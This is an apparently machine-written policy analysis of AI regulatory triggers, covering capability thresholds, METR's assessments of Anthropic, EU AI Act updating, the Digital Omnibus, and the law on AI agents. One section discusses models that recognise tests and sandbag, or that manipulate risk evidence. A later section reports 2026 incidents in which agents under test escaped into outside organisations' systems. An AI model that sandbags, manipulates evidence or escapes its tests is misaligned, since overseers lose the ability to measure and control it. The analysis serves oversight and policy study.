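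Tests can also have too few hard tasks to measure the most capable models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50 percent chance of completing. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so METR gives no precise estimates above that level. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach 16 hours. A legal trigger set at 40 hours would have been untestable just when it began to matter. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also "getting harder to measure".

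A fixed trigger can be too strict as well. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for models capable of "autonomous replication", roughly the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help. A year later Anthropic decided that the abilities it had described did not warrant those safeguards, and used the trigger to prompt further testing instead. It also stopped naming its tests in advance, because "predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative".

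Expiry is not always a fault, though. If a score marks a real danger, the law should keep covering every model above it, however ordinary such models become. But a score of 80 percent on a set of puzzles marks no particular danger, and would only have picked out the best models of a certain year, as the old American export limits picked out the fastest computers.

### Comparing models with the best

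Relative triggers avoid this problem because nobody has to revise them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) proposed independent audits for developers of general-purpose AI whose performance is at most a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months.

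The number of models covered then depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the best widely used model a year ago scored 60 on some scale. If the best one now scores 90, every model above 60 is covered. If it scores only 62, hardly any are, although the models may be just as risky. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and want any such threshold to be easy to change.

A relative trigger also covers the leading models whether or not they are dangerous. In 2019 it would have applied the strictest duties to OpenAI's GPT-2, whose text often became incoherent within a page.

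Failing to cover a dangerous model that trails the leaders is worse. If the best models of one year can help an amateur make a deadly virus, a much smaller model might be able to do the same two years later, but by then it would be too far behind the leaders to be covered. The duties would disappear just as the dangerous ability became cheap. Specialised models cause a related problem, since a model trained on biological data might be dangerous and still do badly on general tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate triggers for specific dangers.

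The AI Act has a partial remedy, because Article 51(1)(b) refers to impact as well as capabilities. The Commission could argue that a widely used model has an impact equivalent to that of the leading models even though it is less capable. That argument would be harder to make for a model with few users and one dangerous skill.

### Naming the harm

Harm-based triggers are meant to cover such a model directly. They require only a judgement about whether the model could make the harm possible, whereas a true risk threshold would require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) observe in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that such estimates for rare events tend to give a broad range rather than a clear line.

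Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, includes several capability triggers. One covers AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Another covers AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

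Neither threshold mentions compute, a test score or other companies' models, so better training methods would not make either obsolete. For the second, Anthropic sensibly suggests comparing the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. If evaluators instead compared each new model with the previous one, each improvement might look too small to count.

Deciding when a model has crossed a capability threshold is difficult. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks and agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Thresholds that use words like "significantly" are hard to assess, and using numbers helps less than one might expect.

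### Has AI doubled the speed of AI progress?

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates research, including research on AI itself. The company worries that models could speed up the development of their successors so much that other dangers, such as help with weapons, would arrive very quickly. It would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also consider it met by a "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

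- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research.
- The automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Double the rate means two years' progress in one, which is a higher bar than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and three times better algorithms:

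3 × 3 = 9

Two such years make 9 × 9 = 81. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in a single year, which is normally three years' work:

3 × 27 = 81

Researchers would have to speed up even more than that, because they also need compute for their experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress then takes nine times as much labour. If AI made researchers only four times as productive, algorithms would improve twice as fast, and overall progress would be 1.5 times the normal rate. That would not meet Anthropic's threshold, even though AI had greatly changed how its researchers work.

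In early November 2026 Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

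Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace of progress and "what we expect from future models", and not on the performance of current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

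The outcome therefore depended on the words "or expect". They let the threshold work as a warning, which is useful if safeguards take time to build. But outsiders cannot easily check a company's expectations, and a less candid company could have understated them.

METR also thought the warning might have come late. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a report Anthropic published in August. METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, and judged that the report understated the acceleration, though it agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

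Anthropic has had trouble with the wording too. It introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised the threshold again that April and July. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress level. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current in early December. The underlying concern stayed much the same for two years, but the text had to be revised more often than most compute thresholds have been.

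### Models that recognise a test

All three forms depend on tests or observations of a model, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The company's safety policy also offers no guarantees about a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

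The main worry with a capability trigger is that a model might deliberately do worse on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. The model would then score below the threshold, and its developer would avoid the duty without having done anything dishonest. A trigger based on the number of training operations doesn't have this weakness, because the model's behavior during a test can't change that number.

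Evaluators can look for signs of sandbagging in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but that reasoning may not include everything that affects the answer. Repeating the test would not help if the model recognises it every time. A drafter can allow for some error by setting the trigger well below the level that causes concern, as Raman and colleagues recommend. No one knows how large this safety margin should be for a model that is hiding what it can do.

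The problem may get worse as AI takes over more of the research that supports risk assessments. Anthropic warns in its policy that much of the key evidence could then be suspect, because AI systems might have manipulated it. The company's August report already includes a review by Claude of one of Anthropic's own risk assessments.

### Who measures?

Bommasani and colleagues recommend checking when people can first measure a quantity, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Capabilities can be measured only later than training compute and are harder to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the results varies.

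| Trigger | When the developer can know | What someone has to measure | What outsiders need to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Operations used | The developer's or data centre's records |
| Fixed score | After training | One test with a specified setup | Access to the model |
| Relative | After training, and again as competitors improve | The same tests on many models | Access to all the leading models |
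| Harm-based | After extensive testing, if at all | Expert judgement, trials and often company data | Deep access to the company |

The duties a law can impose depend on when a developer learns that its model is covered. A developer that learns this only after training can still test the model and restrict its release, but can no longer choose the training data more carefully.

METR's work with Anthropic shows how much access can vary. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It could also test the model for ten business days. Anthropic had a chance to edit METR's summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report and was based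 only on the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

The November assessment went much further. METR saw internal data on training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, and it interviewed staff. This access changed what it could measure. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had hardly accelerated, apart from one jump. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR itself found several plausible interpretations for much of the redacted evidence.

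Inside information can also be weak evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Earlier METR research also showed that people answer such questions unreliably.

Few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialised organisations and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the most advanced AI. Developers choose whether to cooperate, so an evaluator that publishes harsh findings may fear losing access to the next model. Mandatory audits and standard contracts would reduce that pressure.

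### Who decides in doubt?

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer" have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company must obtain an outside review if a report covers models over the research threshold and leaves out important information, but only once Anthropic itself concludes that a model is over the threshold. METR thinks the models may already have crossed it in July, when Anthropic had not concluded that they had. A separate trust that helps govern Anthropic can also request a review, which reduces the problem. New York's hiring law has the same flaw, since employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them, and it lacks that safeguard.

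GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If a legislature adopts a company's threshold, it should not also adopt the company's process for deciding who has crossed it.

The AI Act gives that decision to the Commission, and its compute presumption puts the burden of proof on the provider. A trigger based only on capability needs a similar rule for uncertain cases, because estimates will often fall on both sides of the threshold, as METR's range of 1.3 to 3 did. A law that applied as soon as a doubling was plausible could have covered Anthropic's models in July, while one that required the company to have observed a doubling might still not cover them.

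## Does delegated updating keep rules current?

Compute thresholds and capability triggers both need revising as models improve, and a legislature can leave that job to another body. Delegating this kind of work succeeded under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its members first agreed to halve their production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, by the late 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

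They could act this quickly because the treaty lets members change the limits on chemicals it already lists through a procedure called an adjustment, which no national parliament has to ratify. Members try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough as a last resort. Under the clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the decision binds every member and normally takes effect six months after official notice.

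Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) did not fit this procedure. Manufacturers had adopted them as substitutes because they do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. According to OzonAction's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, members began negotiating over HFCs in 2009 and reached agreement in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. This was a full amendment, so at least twenty members had to ratify it, and it binds only those that do. It entered into force on 1 January 2019, according to the UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). UNEP, the UN's environment agency, now counts more than 170 ratifications.

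Adding HFCs therefore took about ten years, compared with six months for an adjustment to take effect. The comparison is a little unfair, because governments spent much of that time disagreeing about whether to act. But an adjustment only changes a value, such as how much of a chemical a country may produce, while the Kigali Amendment changed the regulatory target by extending an ozone treaty to gases that do not harm the ozone layer. Legislatures can delegate changes of value fairly safely because they have already decided what to regulate and why, but they would have to decide both again for a new target.

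### What the Commission can change alone

The AI Act divides its updating powers in a similar way.

| Part of the AI Act | Who can change it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for systemic risk | Commission, by delegated act | Still 10^25 |
| High-risk uses within eight listed areas | Commission, by delegated act | No additions after the first annual review |
| The eight areas themselves | Parliament and Council | First review due by August 2028 |
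| Banned practices | Parliament and Council | Two bans added in July 2026 |
| Dates on which duties start | Parliament and Council | High-risk duties postponed in July 2026 |

The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it belongs to one of the eight areas, such as employment or education, and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a high risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, the bans and the listed uses are reviewed every year, but the areas only every four years. The annual review does not cover the compute threshold.

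The first annual review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force. Officials had consulted national governments, received 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others, and sorted 3,791 incidents from a database that relies mostly on press reports. About 30 percent of the incidents seemed relevant to the bans or the high-risk list. But the incident data stopped in May 2025, a year before the report came out.

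The Commission added nothing to the high-risk list. Most of the governments it consulted thought changes were premature because the high-risk duties had not yet started. The Commission promised to watch several uses, including debt collection and chatbots that offer companionship or emotional support.

The Commission's delegated power may not extend to some self-help therapy chatbots. One government asked whether such chatbots should be classed as high-risk. The Commission answered that medical device law covers some of them, that the ban on manipulation may cover the most harmful, and that those designed to recognise emotions are already high-risk. Most of the others match no listed use and do not obviously belong to any of the eight areas, so even with good evidence of harm, the Commission might have to ask for a new law.

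### The threshold that has not moved

The Commission's power over the compute threshold looks stronger because it is also a duty. Under Article 51(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty to update the number. But the clause sets no deadline, and the Commission decides when an update is necessary.

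A deadline can make a duty to update rules easier to enforce. A 2012 EU law on biocides, which include disinfectants and rat poison, told the Commission to adopt criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had acted unlawfully. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017. Without such a deadline, anyone who sued over the AI threshold would first have to persuade a court that an update had become necessary.

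An update seemed close in the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief national governments on its plans at a meeting on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the update separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

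The plan was still in place in February 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note that included a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models came first, and the Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. If these are the criteria for designating models individually, the Commission was planning to reconsider the threshold before improving how it catches dangerous models below it.

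*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were about to cross it. Enforcement began in August with the threshold unchanged. In late November the Commission's online text, which incorporates amendments up to 27 July 2026, still gave the threshold as 10^25, and there is no sign that the Commission has adopted a delegated act since then.

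Even a delegated act adopted today would probably not apply before March 2027. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. They can shorten the wait only if both tell the Commission they will not object.

The Commission does not appear to have explained the delay publicly. It may have wanted to keep the rules stable while it prepared to enforce them. Any new number would also have been contentious, whether or not 10^25 is too low. American officials revised their limits on computer exports four times between July 1999 and January 2001, so numerical limits can be updated often. But the computer industry was complaining to those officials that ordinary products needed licences. By contrast, only a few developers train models above 10^25, and they can request exemptions for individual models.

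### Standards and the Code of Practice

The AI Act also leaves much of its technical detail to documents outside the law. For example, it requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust to an "appropriate" degree but doesn't define that degree for a credit-scoring program. European standards organisations are supposed to fill in such details. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching duty.

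This should make the Act easier to keep current, since engineers can revise a standard without a vote in Parliament. So far, though, it has mostly delayed the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

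Part of the trouble was that the Commission made its request seven months before legislators agreed on the Act, so the engineers started work on requirements that could still change. Standards bodies also decide by consensus, which suits electrical plugs better than a field where experts still disagree about how to test a product.

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It relied instead on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it had published on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. Independent experts wrote the Code with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

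The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act requires their providers to assess and mitigate that risk. To do this under the Code, a company has to write down how it will identify serious risks, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test the model, and send the AI Office a report before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole Code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

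The Code arrived much faster than the standards and is easier to revise than the Act, but its legal status is weak. Companies do not have to sign it, and following it does not create the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. Companies still have a useful incentive to sign, because a signatory can use the Code to show how it complies. A company that refuses must satisfy the Commission another way, arguing its case from the Act's very general wording.

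### Why the EU needed another law

The missing standards became urgent as 2 August 2026 approached, the date when most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The Commission had the power to update parts of the high-risk list but not to change that date. In November 2025 it proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. It postpones the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

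According to the European Commission, its proposal would have started the duties for listed uses six months after the Commission confirmed that enough standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, for legal certainty. This lets companies plan for a known date, but the duties will not start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

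Legislators also used the law to ban AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The Commission had found in its annual review that the existing bans probably did not cover these systems. Those bans covered AI that manipulates people into harmful behaviour, but these systems harm their victims without manipulating them.

The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems made for these purposes. They also cover systems whose design makes such output foreseeable and repeatable, unless the provider has taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A general image generator can therefore be covered even if the company selling it never mentions nudity. This avoids the weakness in the intended-purpose test that made the 2021 draft a poor fit for chatbots.

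The bans became law within two months of the annual review because a suitable bill was already under negotiation. ChatGPT had also come out while a bill was still open to changes. The next gap may appear when legislators have no pending bill they can use to fix it.

The EU's legislature worked faster here than the Commission did, which is rather awkward for the case for delegation. The Omnibus went from proposal to adoption in under eight months. More than sixteen months have passed since the Commission was reported to be planning an update to the threshold, which needs only one new number. The difference may be due mostly to the deadline, since legislators knew what would happen on 2 August if they failed to agree.

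### Sensible correction or bought time?

The kinder reading of the Omnibus is that legislators saw that the timetable was unworkable and changed it. Without standards, each company would have had to guess what the high-risk duties meant, pay for compliance, and perhaps pay again when the standards appeared. In some countries, companies would have had no authority to consult about them. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, welcomed the delay. From August, banks still had to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot.

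The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes while Brussels "bought (itself) more time". A supporter of the Act could also object to the delay, because people whom an AI system rejects for a job or a loan will wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection.

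The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that once a company has sold one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. Postponing the start therefore exempts more products. The exemption may not last long for software that changes every few months, but it gives companies a reason to avoid changing old designs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

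Calling the Omnibus "cosmetic" is a little harsh, since it moved industrial machinery largely out of the AI Act and into machinery safety law, and simplified paperwork for smaller companies. It also added fines for developers that fail to give legally required information to a company that turns their product into a high-risk system. The fines could help the firm that ranks job applicants with a general chatbot get this information, though the developer can still avoid the duty by ruling out high-risk uses.

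Whether the delay was a good correction depends largely on whether the standards are ready before December 2027. Legislators postponed the duties because the standards were missing, and by October 2026 only one had appeared. The Omnibus does not move the date again if the others are late, so the EU would have to either enforce duties that companies do not understand or pass another postponement.

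### A bigger job for a small office

The Commission's AI Office has quickly gained a lot of power. Stan reports that since August it has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and seek fines. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator.

With some exceptions, the Omnibus made the office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include many of the best-known chatbots. The office now also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records and demand access to its systems. If a national authority asks the office to investigate one of these systems, the office must say within four months whether it will.

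This is a lot for an office whose model evaluation unit, according to Stan, had 36 staff in July. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the office "adequate resources", but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the law does not guarantee any money. The office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules, but only after investigating them.

The same experts who do all this would also have to handle updates. To revise the threshold properly, the Commission would have to estimate how much compute developers use, test whether models near the threshold are dangerous, and defend its choice to 27 governments. The February priority list put enforcement procedures ahead of everything else, which suggests that the Commission could not do it all at once.

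### Updating rules in the United States

American agencies can revise their own rules too, but the procedure is slow. For most federal rules, an agency has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones. The White House reviews the most significant rules, and companies often sue over the final rules, so officials spend much of their time preparing for a court case. GAO, the congressional auditing office, reported in 2009 that sixteen rules it examined took about four years on average to complete, and the slowest took nearly fourteen.

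Export controls are exempt from most of this procedure. That helps explain how officials replaced the 2022 limits on AI chips in about a year, and why their record is a poor guide to what an ordinary agency could do.

In June 2024, the Supreme Court made another kind of updating, in which agencies reinterpret unclear statutes, less reliable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, herring fishermen objected to paying for the observers that a fisheries agency required on their boats. The statute did not clearly settle who should pay, and the lower courts deferred to the agency under the *Chevron* doctrine. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

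This mainly affects agencies that apply old words to new technology, as the FCC did when it classified AI-generated speech as an "artificial" voice. It matters less when Congress has explicitly given an agency the power to set a number or define a term, which the court accepted Congress can do. Judges then check whether the agency stayed within its authority and made a reasoned decision. An American version of Article 51(3) would therefore have a good chance of surviving, but an agency that tried to stretch an outdated definition without such a clause would take a considerable risk.

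Under California's AI safety law, SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers. This is weaker than delegation because only the legislature can enact the recommendations. SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update the definition by regulation.

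Unlike the EU's threshold clause, SB 53 sets a date, so legislators will at least receive regular advice. But they can ignore it. Congress never fixed its 180-day email rule despite wide agreement that it should, so a recommendation from a state department may not achieve much by itself.

### Accountability and legal certainty

One objection to delegated updating is that unelected officials can change who has to obey a law. The EU has fairly strong safeguards against this, since either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act or withdraw the power to make them. The AI Act's original delegations last five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. However, neither can amend a delegated act, only accept or reject it as a whole.

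Changing a threshold's value can still be a political choice. France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold partly because of how it would affect their own companies, and no scientific finding can settle how much that should count. Parliament therefore has reason to examine a new number closely, though hardly enough to require a new law each time.

The objection is stronger against technical standards. The European organisations that write them are private associations, and experts employed by industry do much of the drafting. For high-risk AI, these organisations have to decide questions that are only partly about engineering, such as how much bias is acceptable in a hiring tool, and Parliament does not vote on the answers.

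Companies worry instead that a rule may change after they have made expensive plans. If the Commission suddenly lowered the threshold, a developer partway through training a model could face duties it had not expected. Raising the threshold would cause much less trouble, since the affected companies would have fewer duties and could complain only about the money they had already spent on compliance.

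Advance notice deals with most of this problem. Chemical manufacturers have to plan factories, and the Montreal Protocol gives its members at least six months' warning of a proposed adjustment and normally another six months before it takes effect. In the EU, developers near the threshold have faced uncertainty even though nothing has changed, because they have known since July 2025 that the number might change, but not when or to what.

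## Do rules written for general-purpose models reach AI agents?

The AI Act's compute threshold, which the Commission has yet to update, applies to models. Companies increasingly sell those models as agents, which write software, make bookings and buy things with little supervision. American lawyers considered such software as early as 1999, when a typical example was a website that took orders overnight.

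### An early rule for electronic agents

A national commission of state-appointed lawyers drafted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act as a template for state laws on electronic contracts, and every state except New York has enacted it. The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that somebody uses to initiate an action or respond to messages "without review or action by an individual". Under the act, two such agents can make a contract even if no person knew about it or saw the terms.

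The drafters assumed that an agent could only follow its programming, but their official comment said that AI might produce agents able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically" during the Act's useful life, and that courts could interpret the definition to include them. The forecast was unusually good, but courts hardly need to reinterpret the definition, because it depends on the absence of human review and would fit almost any kind of program.

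The Act settles rather little, however. Suppose someone asks a shopping agent for 10 boxes of paper, the agent orders 100, and the shop's software accepts. Under the Act a contract can exist, although nobody at either end saw the order. But the Act does not help the customer with the mistake, because the customer's own agent made it, so ordinary contract law has to deal with it. A person who types 100 instead of 10 into a shop's automated system can cancel if the system gave no chance to correct the error, provided they report it promptly and have not benefited from the goods.

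The agent's authority is also unclear. When a human assistant exceeds an employer's instructions, the employer is sometimes not bound by the contract, unless the employer gave the seller reason to think the assistant had permission. The official comment treats an electronic agent as a tool, and people are generally responsible for what they do with their tools. A tool has no authority to exceed, so on that view the customer owes the shop for 100 boxes. The Act does not settle whether the customer can recover the money from the company that built the agent.

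Courts in other countries have begun to deal with similar problems. In 2020 Singapore's highest court upheld cryptocurrency trades that computer programs made at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had known about the mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew, because the program always did the same thing in the same situation. That approach would work less well for an AI agent whose developer cannot predict what it will buy. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, an argument the tribunal called remarkable.

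### Agents on sale in the EU

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In late 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the Act's definition of an AI system might not cover agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The definition refers to outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", while an agent might delete a file or pay a bill.

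The European Commission has since answered this question in its official guidance, which it had updated by May 2026, according to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). Netskope's *Agents and the EU Act* quotes the main conclusion, that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models "are sufficient to cover AI agents". The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes an agent as something that processes input from its environment and takes actions that may affect that environment.

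This seems right, because the outputs listed in the definition are only examples, and choosing to pay a bill is a decision anyway. Guidance does not bind the courts, but it would be odd for a judge to find that some of the most capable AI products are outside the AI Act.

It is harder to say who has which duty. A firm that ranks job applicants with a chatbot has chosen to use it for recruitment, which can give the firm a provider's duties under Article 25. If the firm instead tells an agent to "find us a new accountant", the agent may collect and rank applications without being asked to. The agent cannot be a provider because it is not a legal person. A court would probably hold the firm responsible because the firm set the goal, but the firm may not have known the agent would rank anyone.

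### Agents that got out of tests

In 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing entered or misused other organisations' systems. The agents were not working for customers at the time.

| Developer | When | Outside organisations | Legally relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2026 | RubyGems, a registry of software packages | OpenAI did not report it to the EU's AI Office |
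| OpenAI | July 2026 | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | It affected customers in the EU, and OpenAI reported it |
| Anthropic | Found by late July 2026 | Three organisations | An outside partner was involved, and one of the models was unreleased |
| Google | Announced in September 2026 | Three companies | It happened during a cybersecurity test |

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the cases raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) is the source for the details about Anthropic, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes the Google incident.

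### Does the AI Act apply before release?

The AI Act is product law, so most of its duties begin when a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Article 2(8), quoted by Apollo Research, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before then. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, repeats this exclusion and mentions no exception for accidents.

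Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He added that the law was never written with agents escaping from tests in mind, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. An unnamed Commission official took a narrower position, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

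The lifecycle argument has some support in the Act. A provider sometimes has to notify the Commission about a model's training compute before releasing the model. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, also calls for companies to manage risks during development. But Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, warns against confusing the duties that apply to a covered model before its release with the question of whether the Act covers a model at all. If a company tests a model and then abandons it, it is unclear why a duty that depends on the model reaching the market would apply to the test.

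The official's argument about escapes fits poorly with the Act's definition of putting a system into service. The Act defines this as supplying the system for its intended purpose, either to a customer for first use or for the provider's "own use in the Union". Nobody supplied the escaped agents to Hugging Face, and breaking into it was not their intended purpose. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping.

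An accidental break-in hardly fits the Act's definition of testing in "real world conditions", which is testing a provider does outside the laboratory to gather data and check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The Commission therefore probably can't rely on the fact that Article 2(8) does not exempt such testing.

The Commission could draw a better analogy from EU chemicals law, which Pistillo uses to explain the AI Act's separate exemption for systems that companies develop and use solely for scientific research. The chemicals law defines scientific research as work "under controlled conditions" with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Under official guidance, researchers need procedures to limit people's exposure. By analogy, a developer without proper containment would lose its exemption. But Article 2(8) contains no such condition, and a court could conclude that legislators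 chose not to add one.

The Court of Justice might still read the exclusion narrowly, as it did with the exemption for gene editing. It could cite Recital 97, under which models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". But the same recital leaves out models that developers use before release solely for research, development and prototyping. A recital cannot override an article, and judges are usually reluctant to extend a rule that carries large fines.

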